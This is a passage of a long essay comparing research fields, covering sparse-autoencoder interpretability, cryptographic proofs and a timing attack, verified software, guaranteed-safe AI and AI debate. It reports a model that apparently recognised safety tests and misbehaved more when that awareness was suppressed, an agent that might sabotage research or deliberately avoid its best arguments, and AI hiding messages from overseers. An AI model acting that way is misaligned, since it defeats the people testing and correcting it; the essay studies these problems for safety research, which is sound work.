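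In January 2024 the institute said it would put policy and public communication ahead of technical research, mainly because it considered alignment research extremely unlikely to succeed before AI became dangerous. Its researchers who studied ideal agents left later that year. In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published a book calling for an international halt to the development of superhuman AI.

These statements imply that progress was too slow, since a theory that seemed a few years from guiding real designs would have been worth finishing. They contain no retraction of any theorem and no claim that studying ideal agents was misguided. Outsiders can't easily tell whether the research was unproductive or just too slow for the time available, particularly when part of it is private. Interest in the mathematics has continued since the institute stopped focusing on it. *Betting on what is neither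 verifiable nor falsifiable* uses the same market to study how people could bet on questions that no evidence will ever settle.

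## What happened when interpretability was scored by reconstruction error?

The theory of ideal agents is little help in understanding the networks people actually build. Mechanistic interpretability tries to work out how those networks compute their answers. Someone who could follow a network's internal computation might notice that it was planning to deceive people, even if everything it wrote looked harmless. The approach is to break the network into parts that are easier to understand than the whole, as Anthropic (2023) explained in an influential paper.

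The obvious parts of a network are its neurons, each of which turns its inputs into a single number, its activation. But many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. The best-known example, in an image network, responded to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own pattern of activity across several neurons. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, an explanation for lay readers, describes a tiny network that Anthropic trained to store 400 features with 30 neurons.

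Two neurons can hold five concepts in this way. If the two activations are treated as coordinates, the concepts can be spaced evenly around a circle, 72 degrees apart, with "apple" between "dog" and "heart". A concept's reading is how far the network's state extends in that concept's direction. When only "dog" is active, "dog" reads 1 and "apple" reads cos 72°, or about 0.31. When "dog" and "heart" are both active, "apple" reads 0.31 + 0.31 = 0.62, while "dog" reads only 1 − 0.81 = 0.19. "Apple" now has the highest reading even though it is inactive. Superposition therefore works only if few concepts are active at once.

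### A dictionary for activations

If few concepts are active at once, a second network might be able to separate them. The standard tool for this is the sparse autoencoder. Researchers run a language model on a large amount of text and record the list of activations, x, at one layer for each token. The autoencoder's first half, the encoder, turns x into a much longer list f, whose entries are called latents and are mostly zero. Its second half, the decoder, gives each latent i a fixed direction dᵢ and tries to rebuild the original activations from the latents that are active:

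$$\hat{x} = c + \sum_i f_i \, d_i$$

Here c is a constant. Training adjusts both halves to lower the loss

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \cdot (\text{number of active latents})$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, and λ sets its strength. (Early versions penalized the total size of the latents instead of counting them.) After training, a person or a language model reads the passages that activate each latent most strongly and writes a label for it, such as "mentions of living rooms".

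The loss doesn't require the latents to mean anything to a person. Researchers hoped that a dictionary that rebuilds activations from a few pieces at a time would find the pieces the model uses. They couldn't check this against a list of the model's true concepts because they had no such list, but a computer could measure reconstruction error and sparsity on any text without labels or human raters. Anyone with a new design could show that it had a lower error than older ones for the same number of active latents. Researchers published at least eight designs between October 2023 and December 2024. When Anthropic announced *Towards Monosemanticity*, its 2023 paper on the method, it wrote that the next main obstacle to interpreting large models was "engineering rather than science".

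### A better score from a worse dictionary

A small example shows how the loss can favour a less useful dictionary. Suppose a model reads 1,000 tokens, all in English or French. One hundred concern living rooms and one concerns explosives. Each language and subject has its own direction in the activations, at right angles to the others, and adds 1 along that direction when present. The dictionary has room for four latents, and each active latent adds 0.1 to the loss.

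Dictionary A has one latent each for English, French, living rooms and explosives. Dictionary B has latents for English, French, "living room in English" and "living room in French", but none for explosives.

| Tokens | Loss per token, A | Loss per token, B |
|---|---|---|
| 899 on neither subject | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 100 on living rooms | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 1 on explosives | 0.2 | 1.1 |
| Total loss | 110.1 | 101.0 |

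Dictionary B has the lower loss, although it splits one concept in two and misses the other completely. A larger dictionary could also represent explosives, but the split would still reduce the loss, because it uses one fewer latent whenever the text mentions a living room.

Researchers have found both faults in practice. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested four leading designs on artificial data whose true features were known. Three of them explained about 71% of the variation in the data but recovered only 7% to 9% of the features.

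A latent can detect a phrase in one language and miss it in another. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) describes a latent that detects the phrase "living room" in English sentences with a score of 0.99. The score is the chance that a detector ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. On French translations the latent scored 0.64, and it was not active at all on the French for "living room".

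### Tests on practical tasks

Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether sparse autoencoders helped with an existing practice, probing. A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations and predicts some fact about the text, such as whether a headline made the front page. They collected 113 such tasks and compared probes that used the autoencoders' latents with five standard methods that used the raw activations. The simplest was logistic regression, a linear classifier.

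With so many methods, one of them will win some tasks by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore asked whether having sparse autoencoders among the options would help someone who picks the best method for each task on one set of examples and then uses it on another. With plenty of data, this person would choose sparse autoencoders for 14 of the 113 tasks and do slightly worse on average than without them.

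They then tried harder conditions, where they expected ready-made concepts to help most. They cut the training data to as few as two examples, made one answer much rarer than the other, and randomly mislabeled up to half the training examples. The latents did not meaningfully improve results in any of these conditions. Logistic regression generally did better on eight tasks where the test examples differed in kind from the training examples, for instance by being in another language.

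An earlier Anthropic study found a small advantage for latents on a single dataset, using each latent's highest value anywhere in the text. When Kantamneni and colleagues used the same method, the share of tasks on which latents won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. They then gave the ordinary probes a better way to combine information from the whole text, and the share fell to 8.7%. In a post about the study, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they write that they "really wanted SAEs to win" and were repeatedly fooled by promising results that disappeared once they found a strong baseline.

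They also compared the eight designs and found that newer ones did slightly better at probing, but the difference was not statistically significant. More than a year of improving scores had produced little detectable gain on these tasks.

In March 2025 the interpretability team at Google DeepMind reported similar results on a task closer to safety. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained probes to detect harmful requests to a chatbot, then tested them on requests from other sources, disguised with jailbreaks that were not in the training data. The test also included harmless requests that looked harmful, such as one to repeat a dangerous instruction in capital letters.

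A linear probe on the raw activations scored 0.999 on this test. A probe using a single autoencoder latent could not fit the training examples. A probe using about 20 latents could fit them, but it did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the new requests. Training the autoencoder further on chatbot conversations closed only about half the gap.

Smith and colleagues also trained a linear probe on the rebuilt activations. It scored only 0.0018 lower than a probe on the original activations when tested on requests like those in training, but 0.048 lower on the new requests. The reconstruction had therefore discarded information that mattered for recognizing unfamiliar forms of harm, and the reconstruction error did not show this.

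The team stopped giving priority to basic research on sparse autoencoders and suggested that the field had invested too much in them, though it did not call them useless. Smith and colleagues were no longer sure that even a perfect dictionary should beat a linear probe, since "harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of the concepts a model uses. Kantamneni and colleagues likewise describe probing as a proxy, though a better one than reconstruction error. Both sets of results count against the claim that a better reconstruction makes a more useful tool, but they are weaker evidence about whether the latents correspond to anything real in the model.

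### Finding what nobody is looking for

Defenders of sparse autoencoders can reply that probing tests them on the wrong task. Training a linear probe requires labelled examples, so somebody must already know what to look for, whereas a sparse autoencoder needs no labels and might find a concept nobody had thought of.

The DeepMind team came to hold a version of this view. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) credit sparse autoencoders and related tools with several discoveries, including signs that a model represents whether it knows facts about a person and that it plans ahead. But they think researchers do better by building a dataset once there is something specific to study.

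Even as tools for discovery, sparse autoencoders have had less of an advantage than first seemed. Through a latent for question marks, Smith and colleagues found that all the questions in their data were harmless, so a probe could have used question marks as a sign that text was harmless. They doubted that they would have noticed this with linear probes alone. Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar flaw using latents, but they could also find it by running an ordinary probe over a large collection of text and seeing what activated it.

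Discovery is also harder to score than detection. One way to score it is to train a model to have a hidden goal and challenge other teams to find it. Sparse autoencoders helped teams do this in one experiment. Nanda and colleagues admire the experiment but note that the teams also received data containing some obviously suspicious documents, so part of the success amounted to a sophisticated text search.

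### Choosing a better proxy

Nanda and colleagues spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, and write that in the first six months they learned little about whether the method could do what they hoped. Zero reconstruction error would have been wonderful, but they could not say what it meant to reduce the error without eliminating it. They now recommend choosing a task where success would persuade a researcher that they had made progress toward the real goal. They add that Goodhart's law applies to these tasks too. For example, a lie detector that catches only models that write "I should lie now" would do well on a test and fail against real deception.

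In their main example, from Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misbehaviour in the company's existing safety tests, apparently because it had become good at detecting tests. Researchers found a direction in its activations that corresponded to this awareness. When they subtracted it while the model ran, the rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders, which their developers had hoped would find cleaner directions, did no better than this simpler method.

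Some readers thought the new policy gave up too much. One commenter argued that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their theories would be good for, and that asking for a practical use steers people away from important discoveries. Nanda and colleagues agree that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but expect too many to do so anyway because they enjoy it.

### Back to neurons

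In 2026 researchers began to question the hypothesis behind the method. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons describe a language model's computation as sparsely as autoencoders do. That October, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argued that the field had misread its evidence for superposition. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped to find the original example, a circuit in which an image network seemed to represent cars across unrelated dog neurons. It was the only example the researchers had seen, and Cammarata now thinks that nothing in the network uses this supposed representation.

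Cammarata's preliminary audit covers Qwen3-32B, an open language model, and counts each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. About 90% of these positive and negative sides have one main job, and about 2% to 4% remain unexplained. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. The 90% figure depends on what counts as one job, and Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis.

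A companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), gives firmer numbers for one model. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations examined raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 models and found that larger models need a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number of them. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about twenty times as many neurons per token as the smallest, so a small share of a very large network can still be too many neurons for a person to follow.

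In related work that Anthropic published in November, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined both what activates neurons and what they contribute to a model's output. One neuron responds to text about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and to text about the Gospel of John, and it makes the word "John" more likely in both. Its responses seem arbitrary if one looks only at what activates it. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases.

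Shone and Dunlap then tested neurons on practical tasks in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. Neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but they helped an auditor find hidden behaviour. Sparse autoencoders have a similar record, but they require training a second network.

If Cammarata is right, much of the effort since 2023 went into untangling something that was mostly not tangled. That would be a serious case of crowding out only if studying neurons directly would have worked at the time. It might not have, since Cammarata attributes the clearer picture partly to better tools and newer models.

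On December 3, 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced that it too had changed direction. For years its main aim had been to understand networks fully by breaking them into parts. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that over the past year the team had turned towards work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, alongside new research on how models think. It did so partly because newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading it reveals less. Claude and other systems have also misbehaved in real incidents, and investigators need to know what the models were "thinking".

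### Why did this correction come sooner?

The DeepMind team changed course 17 months after Anthropic's 2023 paper. In research on image perturbations, the main criticism came in 2018, about four years after the fast gradient sign method, and researchers kept setting leaderboard records for another six years. This comparison makes interpretability look somewhat better than it should, because it compares leading teams' decisions with a whole field's output. In December 2025, Nanda and colleagues still thought that most interpretability researchers preferred curiosity-driven basic science.

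The best-supported explanation is that practical tests were available and easy to run. Nanda and colleagues write that without such tasks they would have struggled to reach their conclusion about sparse autoencoders with any confidence. Linear probes already existed, ran on the same activations and gave a clear result. Researchers working on image perturbations had no equally simple baseline and hardly any deployed systems on which to test a defence. The point about image perturbations is an inference, but it fits how rarely anyone tested those defences against real attackers.

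Researchers also left to work on new problems. Both teams say they changed direction partly because AI had progressed, and one urgent new problem was that models could recognize tests. Their statements are good evidence of their motives, but they also suggest that the teams might have moved on even if sparse autoencoders had done better. Researchers similarly moved from adversarial examples to language models, though only after about a decade.

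Self-criticism by the people who built the tools doesn't explain the difference. Rajamanoharan helped design two of the eight autoencoders and worked on both sets of negative results. Goodfellow criticized the norm ball just as openly in 2018, but most research on it continued.

The size of the field may matter more. The interviewer Wiblin describes mechanistic interpretability as growing from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years, so a few teams can change its direction. Adversarial machine learning was much larger, and its papers came from many independent groups. But nobody has shown that this difference in size explains why the two fields changed direction at different speeds. Nor has anyone shown that teams hired to make AI safe give up a failing method sooner than academics who need publications.

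## What do proofs of security and safety leave to their assumptions?

A correct proof covers every case its assumptions allow, so it doesn't need a separate test like the simple probe interpretability researchers could use to check a low reconstruction error. But someone still has to check whether the assumptions hold, and cryptographers have decades of experience with assumptions that failed.

### How people robbed cash machines

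In the early 1990s banks were the biggest users of cryptography after governments, mainly because of cash machines. A typical system computed a customer's PIN by encrypting the account number with a secret key. In an example from Ross Anderson's *Why Cryptosystems Fail* (1993), the account number 8807012345691715 encrypts to A2CE126C69AEC82D. The first four characters, A2CE, become 0224 when the letters are converted to digits, and the bank adds 6565 so that the customer can use 6789 as the PIN. Anyone who learned the key could forge a card for any account, so manufacturers sold locked devices to protect the key, and designers planned for criminals with the skills of a government signals agency.

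Anderson interviewed former bank employees and criminals, and went through statements from victims. The thieves had rarely bothered with the encryption:

- A bank clerk in Hastings issued an extra card for a customer's account and made 43 withdrawals of £200. When she complained, the bank didn't believe her.
- Two men in Winchester watched people type their PINs, picked up the receipts they dropped, and copied the account numbers onto blank cards.
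- A large bank stored the encrypted PIN on the card without tying it to the account. A thief could put someone else's account number on his own card and keep using his own PIN.
- A small institution gave every customer the same PIN because of a programming error. Nobody noticed for some time, because strict handling rules meant that employees only ever saw their own.

Anderson also listed the technical weaknesses that most worried equipment makers. Only two of these had led to losses, and he thought both could equally count as implementation failures.

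Anderson's sample was not neutral, because he was an expert witness for the customers when 2,000 people sued 13 banks for £2 million (Anderson 2015, *Why Cryptosystems Still Fail*). He may also have missed thefts by skilled thieves who left no trace. But a senior scientist from the US National Security Agency who heard him speak said that the vast majority of security failures occur in the details of implementation.

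Anderson blamed the mistaken threat model partly on the military, which had supplied the industry's first experts, and partly on conferences and papers that kept repeating the consensus. Secrecy then protected the model. When customers complained, British banks told them they were lying or mistaken. American banks had to refund a disputed withdrawal unless they could prove the customer was cheating, which encouraged them to invest in security.

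He also thought that most research and development in computer security had little relevance to real needs, and that researchers ignored blunders because they found them uninteresting. This is a claim of crowding out, though it rests on one expert's judgement and not a count. He did identify a better problem that people could already have worked on, while critics of the norm ball often had no such alternative. At one bank, for example, two employees had to share control of unissued cards and PINs. When a manager dropped the rule to save money, losses rose tenfold.

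### What a security proof proves

Those banks mostly used encryption badly. Even when people use it well, cryptographers can seldom prove outright that nobody will break it. Instead they prove a reduction, which shows that anyone who could break the scheme could also solve a problem that mathematicians have long failed to solve, such as factoring very large numbers.

Michael Rabin's 1979 scheme has an unusually simple reduction. The recipient multiplies two secret primes and publishes the product n. A sender squares the message m, divides by n and transmits the remainder. Reading the message means finding a square root of that remainder modulo n, which is easy for anyone who knows the primes.

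Suppose somebody wrote a program that found these square roots without the primes. It could then be used to factor n. With n = 77, pick a number at random, say 10. Its square is 100, which leaves a remainder of 23. Give the program only the 23, and it might return 45, because 45² = 2,025 also leaves 23. The difference between the two roots shares a factor with 77:

$$\gcd(45 - 10,\ 77) = \gcd(35,\ 77) = 7$$

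Most such remainders have four square roots, and the program's answer doesn't depend on which one we started from, so this works about half the time, and a few tries are enough. Breaking the scheme is therefore at least as hard as factoring.

If an attacker can persuade the owner to decrypt a message, the attacker can send 23, get back 45, and factor 77 by the same calculation. The proof is still correct, but it assumed an attacker who couldn't ask for decryptions. In response, cryptographers wrote stronger definitions of security, in which the attacker may ask the owner to decrypt any message except the one under attack, and then designed schemes they could prove met those definitions.

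### Finding a key with a clock

These stronger definitions still described a computation only by its inputs and outputs. Paul Kocher's 1996 paper *Timing Attacks on Implementations of Diffie-Hellman, RSA, DSS, and Other Systems* showed that the time a computation takes can be enough to reveal the whole secret key.

Two of the most widely used systems raise a number y, which an eavesdropper can know, to a secret power x:

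$$R = y^x \bmod n$$

A simple program goes through the binary digits of x in turn. It squares the running result at every step, but multiplies by y only when the digit is 1. The time each multiplication takes varies slightly with the numbers involved.

The attacker records the total time for many values of y and then finds the digits one by one. Once the attacker knows the digits so far, they can repeat the calculation up to that point and predict, for each y, how long the next step would take if the next digit were 1. Subtracting these predictions from the recorded totals removes one source of variation if the guess is right and adds unrelated variation if it is wrong. If 100 steps each contribute a variance of 1, a right guess lowers the total variance from 100 to 99, and a wrong one raises it to 101.

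Kocher tried this on a cryptographic toolkit running on an ordinary PC. With 250 timings, the right guess gave the lower variance in 2,168 of 2,450 trials, or 88%. The attacker can also detect and correct a wrong guess, because later guesses stop reducing the variance. The attack takes only about four times as much computation as the victim did.

Random delays are a weak defence. If an attack needs 1,000 timings when they vary by 10 milliseconds, a delay that varies by a full second raises this to

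$$\left(\frac{1000}{10}\right)^2 \times 1000 = 10^7$$

timings, which Kocher considered too small a margin. He recommended blinding, in which the computer multiplies each message by a secret random number first and undoes the effect afterwards. The attacker then doesn't know which numbers the computer is working on and can't predict the times. Kocher added that this "does not provably prevent timing attacks", since a maliciously designed program could still give the key away through its running times.

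Cryptographers later brought leakage into the formal model. In 2003 Yuval Ishai, Amit Sahai and David Wagner considered an attacker who can read a limited number of wires inside a chip while it computes. The chip can protect a secret bit by storing it as several random bits whose sum is odd if the secret is 1 and even if it is 0. For example, it might store a 1 as 0, 1, 0 or 1, 1, 1. Any two of the three bits look like coin flips. Ishai and colleagues proved that a chip can carry out whole computations on bits stored this way without revealing anything useful to this attacker.

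The new model assumes that an attacker gets clear readings of a few wires, but measuring a chip's power consumption gives a noisy reading of every wire. About a decade later, other cryptographers proved that the protection carries over if the readings are noisy enough. An engineer still has to measure how noisy a particular chip is.

### Are such proofs worth having?

In *Another look at "provable security"*, the mathematicians Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes (2007) examined several typical results of this kind. In some cases the formalism agreed with common sense, but in others they found simple, convincing arguments for rejecting what the proof seemed to imply. They concluded that the theorem-and-proof style is "often of limited relevance" to the security of such systems and frequently produces confusing and misleading papers. Their later overview, *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security*,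 lists side channels, which leak information through things like running time, under the heading "Inadequate Definitions".

A proof can also be correct but too weak to matter. Suppose a reduction must run the attack about a trillion (2⁴⁰) times to solve the hard problem. If the hard problem takes 2¹²⁸ steps, the proof guarantees only that an attack takes at least 2⁸⁸ steps, a difference that a buyer who sees the words "provably secure" is unlikely to ask about.

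Cryptographers who work this way reply that the critics are attacking rigorous analysis itself, a central theme of their field. The history of the definitions supports them. Because cryptographers had written down what an attacker could do, they could see that decryption requests and timings were missing, add them, and prove something new. An informal claim that a scheme was "strong" would have been harder to correct. Koblitz and Menezes have a stronger case about how people read the results. Both sides can be right, since a definition can be useful to researchers even if the theorem built on it misleads a customer.

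### Sixteen bugs in proved programs

Engineers can also prove that a program meets its specification, with a computer checking every step. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, looked for bugs in three such programs, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. All three are research prototypes that keep copies of data on several servers, so that a service can survive the failure of one. The search turned up 16 bugs:

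| Where the bug was | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unproved code connecting the program to the network and disk | 11 | The network delivers an old update twice, and it overwrites a newer one |
| Specification | 2 | Nothing requires the server to carry out each request only once |
| Verification tools | 3 | The proving software crashes, and the tool reports that the program is correct |

After more than eight months, Fonseca and colleagues had found no bugs in the protocols, the notoriously hard-to-get-right rules by which the servers agree with one another. Four widely used systems without proofs had 12 protocol bugs in a single year of reports. Those systems are much larger and do more, so the totals aren't comparable, but all four had at least one such bug. The researchers' explanation for finding none is that a proved component can fail only if a programmer makes a mistake and a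 second mistake, in the specification or the tools, happens to hide it.

A specification can be precise and still not match what its users expect. IronFleet's specification did not require the server to filter out duplicate requests. When Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to remove that filtering, the program still passed verification. A payment service built on the altered program could have charged a customer twice. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the omission and understood the guarantee differently.

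The connecting code is usually a few hundred lines, a tiny share of what the proofs assume. IronFleet had the fewest unproved components and none of the 11 connection bugs. Three prototypes are a small sample, but the proofs appear to have worked where they applied and to have narrowed down where testers should look. Fonseca and colleagues' testing software, aimed mainly at these connections, could detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

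### Can anyone write down the world?

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to obtain guarantees about AI systems whose outside world may include roads, hospitals and people, whereas a server's is mostly a network and a disk. In the proposal, a world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings, a specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier shows that the system meets the specification within the model. The verifier may produce a proof or an upper limit on the probability of failure.

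They turn to proofs because testing can miss things. OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months, and users got around its safety measures within a day of release. They also point to bridges, about a quarter of which collapsed within the decade when built in the 1870s, before better theory brought the rate below 0.4% per decade. The comparison supports using mathematical models, but engineers also had many collapsed bridges to learn from.

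The world model, the specification and the verifier can each be more or less rigorous. A world model might be an opaque simulator learned from data, a set of causal models that experts have audited, or a description proved consistent with the laws of physics. Specifications range from the opinions of human judges to a complete encoding of everything people might want. A weak verifier runs a few tests, and the strongest produces a proof short enough for a person to read.

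Dalrymple and colleagues accept that a world model will have errors, and give a simple way to allow for them. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and a proof shows that the system is safe for n steps within the model, then the probability that it is safe in reality is at least

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

With ε = 0.1%, this gives about 90% for 100 steps but only 37% for 1,000. One remedy is to approve the system for a short period and then check it again. But the proof can't supply ε, so somebody has to estimate it from observation.

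In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular tool for testing programs, argues that this approach hasn't solved the problem but "just moved it around a bit". Its advocates now have to show that the world model matches the world.

The most disputed example is DNA synthesis. Before they co-wrote the 2024 paper, Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed safety proofs for machines that manufacture DNA. Hatfield-Dodds says that proving a sequence safe for humans would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. In *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, Nora Ammann, another co-author of the 2024 paper, replies that a model can be cautious without being exact, just as it can correctly put the temperature below 50 degrees without giving a precise figure. For a new virus, a program could check every viral protein against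 every protein on the surface of human cells, and reject the virus if any pair might let it into a cell. This would also rule out some useful gene therapies, and Ammann says the wider plan is beyond current capabilities.

In a comment on the reply, Omohundro said he and Tegmark had meant something much simpler. Biosafety experts would list the permitted sequences, and the machine would provably make only those.

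These proposals would prove very different things. Omohundro's proof concerns a machine and resembles what engineers have already done for servers, though it also has to cover physical tampering. It relies on experts to judge the biology, so the machine will make a dangerous sequence if they approve it. Ammann's proof would cover some of the biology, but only entry into human cells, so a virus that destroyed wheat would pass.

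Ammann concedes that the approach isn't promising for chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended for anyone to specify what is safe. She expects it to work better for electrical grids and supply chains. Hatfield-Dodds answered in the comments that advocates point to closed, well-understood settings when they argue that guarantees are feasible, and to near-future AI in general when they argue that guarantees are necessary. (He granted that these were often different advocates.)

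Ammann proposes a way to use AI that is too dangerous to talk to. People would give it only problems with a single correct solution, and accept the solution only with a proof that it is correct and unique. The AI could then only answer or decline, so it could not hide a message in its choice of words. A commenter asked what share of economically valuable work could take this form. The importance of the approach depends on that share, but neither the reply nor the discussion gives a figure.

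Dalrymple and colleagues point out that every plan for safe AI relies on assumptions about the world, and that theirs at least makes them explicit. Written definitions gave cryptographers the same advantage. Stating assumptions helps only if someone notices when one fails, so advocates also want a monitor that compares the model's predictions with events and hands control to a simpler backup system when they diverge. The bugs in the three server programs show why people should keep testing what a proof takes for granted, so Hatfield-Dodds, who likes monitors, goes too far in saying that they would be pointless if there really were a guarantee. He has a better case against the word "guaranteed", which may persuade people to drop other precautions, as with certificates for image classifiers.

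AI systems have become far better at finding formal proofs since 2024, as the paper predicted. That makes the verifier easier to build. It helps much less with the other two parts, because no proof can show that a model matches the world or that a specification includes everything people care about.

### Two debaters and a weaker judge

Some questions have no formal specification, but a person might recognize the right answer after hearing the arguments. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed training two AI systems to debate such questions in front of a human judge who knows less than either system.

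They supported the idea with an analogy from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. A judge with limited time can solve easy problems alone. With one adviser, the judge can also settle problems whose solutions are quick to check, such as sudoku. With two advisers who argue against each other, the judge can settle a much larger class called PSPACE, which includes working out who wins a board game of limited length.

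Suppose one debater says that White can force a win from some chess position within 20 moves. With about 30 legal moves at each turn, checking every possible continuation would mean examining

$$30^{40} \approx 10^{59}$$

games. In a debate, one side plays White and the other plays Black, and the judge looks only at how the game ends. If the claim is true, a perfect player can win as White whatever Black does.

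This result assumes debaters who play perfectly, however much computation that takes, like the unlimited reasoners in the theory of ideal agents. Real debaters can lose while defending the truth. By 2020 researchers had identified a serious case, the obfuscated arguments problem, in which a dishonest debater breaks a false claim into many parts. Only one part is wrong, and neither debater can work out which.

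*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) illustrates this with prime numbers. In a small version, a debater who claims that 9,991 (which is 97 × 103) is prime could split the argument into ten parts: no number from 2 to 10 divides it, none from 11 to 20, and so on up to 99. Only the last part is false, and anyone can find the mistake. If the number has hundreds of digits, a computer can quickly show that it isn't prime without finding a factor. The honest debater then knows that the argument is wrong but loses because they can't say where.

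In 2023 Irving and two colleagues designed debates in which an honest debater needs only a feasible amount of computation, even against an opponent with far more. Their results apply when a feasible step-by-step procedure would settle the question, so that the judge can check a single disputed step. The results help less when a system reaches the answer through something like intuition and can't write out the steps.

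In the 2025 protocol, the first debater, the prover, still divides the claim into parts. The second, the estimator, now gives a probability that each part is true instead of having to find the false part. The prover must then pick one of these estimates and argue that it is too high or too low.

In the example with ten parts, suppose the factor is equally likely to be in any of the ranges. The estimator knows that one part is false and gives each a 90% chance of being true. A prover who doesn't know where the factor is can't reliably show that any particular estimate is wrong. The ten estimates imply one false part on average, so the judge has no reason to accept that the number is prime, and the prover can no longer win by dividing the claim into parts that nobody can check. According to *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, if the prover tries the same trick in the next round,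 the estimate will be off by at most 1/q², where q is the number of parts, which is one percentage point with ten parts.

The theorem assumes stability, meaning roughly that small errors in the estimates don't change the conclusion. Some true claims may have no stable argument, so an honest prover could fail to establish them.

### What the theorem leaves to experiment

Later in this line of work, in 2025, Marie Buhl, Irving and colleagues sketched what else would have to be true for debate to make a real system safe. They wrote it as a safety case, which is a structured argument that a particular system is safe to use in a particular setting. Their system is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for instance by reporting false results. The argument rests on four claims:

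- Training has made the agent good at debate.
- An agent that is good at debate is mostly honest.
- It stays honest while people use it.
- The setting can tolerate some errors.

The theorems mainly concern the second claim, and even there they don't establish how often human judges make mistakes. The first claim depends on whether training ever leads the agent to try the best arguments, and the agent might deliberately avoid them. The third requires continued training and checking after release. The fourth limits where the system could be used, because a mostly honest agent might still tell one disastrous lie. The sketch presents these as open research problems and doesn't claim that any existing system is safe.

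Cryptographers made progress on gaps like these because people studied real attacks, and the next definition could include the attacker's ability that the last one had left out. Anderson wanted to make learning from failures routine, as it is in aviation. A specification would list every known way the system can fail and explain how its designers prevent each one, independent experts would check the explanation, and users would report every incident.

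Researchers can start testing assumptions before an incident occurs. Fonseca and colleagues deliberately damaged programs to see whether the verifier would reject them. Someone could likewise put a known error into a world model and see whether the monitor detects it, or give human judges debates with a hidden flaw and count how often they miss it. Such tests matter more for very capable AI than they did for cash machines. A bank could refund the £8,600 that the clerk in Hastings stole and change its procedures, but Dalrymple and colleagues are concerned with failures that might leave nobody able to make such corrections.

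## Why do convenient formal problems win?

Anderson thought that security researchers ignored the blunders behind bank thefts because they found them uninteresting. Three decades earlier, in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), Thomas Kuhn had described a similar preference across the sciences, and mostly approved of it. Kuhn wrote that scientists spend much of their time on puzzles, meaning problems that test their skill and that they can assume have a solution. A jigsaw with pieces from two different boxes isn't a puzzle in this sense, because it may be impossible to finish, and finding a cure for cancer often isn't one either.

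A puzzle also needs rules. A child who scatters jigsaw pieces on a table may make a better picture than the one on the box, but hasn't solved the jigsaw. Scientists get their rules from a paradigm, the set of past achievements that a field treats as models for new work. Kuhn wrote that a paradigm can "insulate the community" from socially important problems that don't fit the form of a puzzle, and that such problems can be a distraction. He thought fields seem to progress quickly because people pick problems that anyone ingenious enough should be able to solve.

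The perturbation problem fits Kuhn's description of a puzzle well. The ball of allowed perturbations and the test set supplied the rules, and researchers had reason to expect a solution, since changes that small don't fool people. But Kuhn's account explains only why researchers like puzzles in general. Explaining why they choose one puzzle over another takes more specific accounts, and the evidence for those is patchy.

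### Scoring without people

One explanation is that researchers choose problems a computer can score. The bird-or-bicycle contest that Brown and colleagues proposed allows a rough comparison. It relied on human raters, so each team could make only ten attacks a day. Researchers working inside the norm ball could attack all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images as often as their computers allowed, and most researchers kept working on that problem.

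Besides needing paid raters, the contest gave no credit for small improvements and set a much harder problem, so people might have avoided it even if the labels had been free.

A score that is easy to compute can also rise for the wrong reason. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) combined each language model's results on ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score, and found that results on many safety benchmarks were closely correlated with it. On such a benchmark, a company can report progress on safety when all it has done is train a more capable model. The correlation is sometimes legitimate, since a model can't answer truthfully unless it knows the answer. But if the score will rise anyway as models improve, a safety researcher who works to raise it adds little.

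### Tools that researchers already own

People may also pick problems that suit the methods they know. Sommer and Paxson (2010) described a case from network security in *Outside the Closed World*. Researchers had borrowed methods from machine learning and published many detectors that learned what normal traffic looked like and flagged anything unusual, but few people who ran real networks used them.

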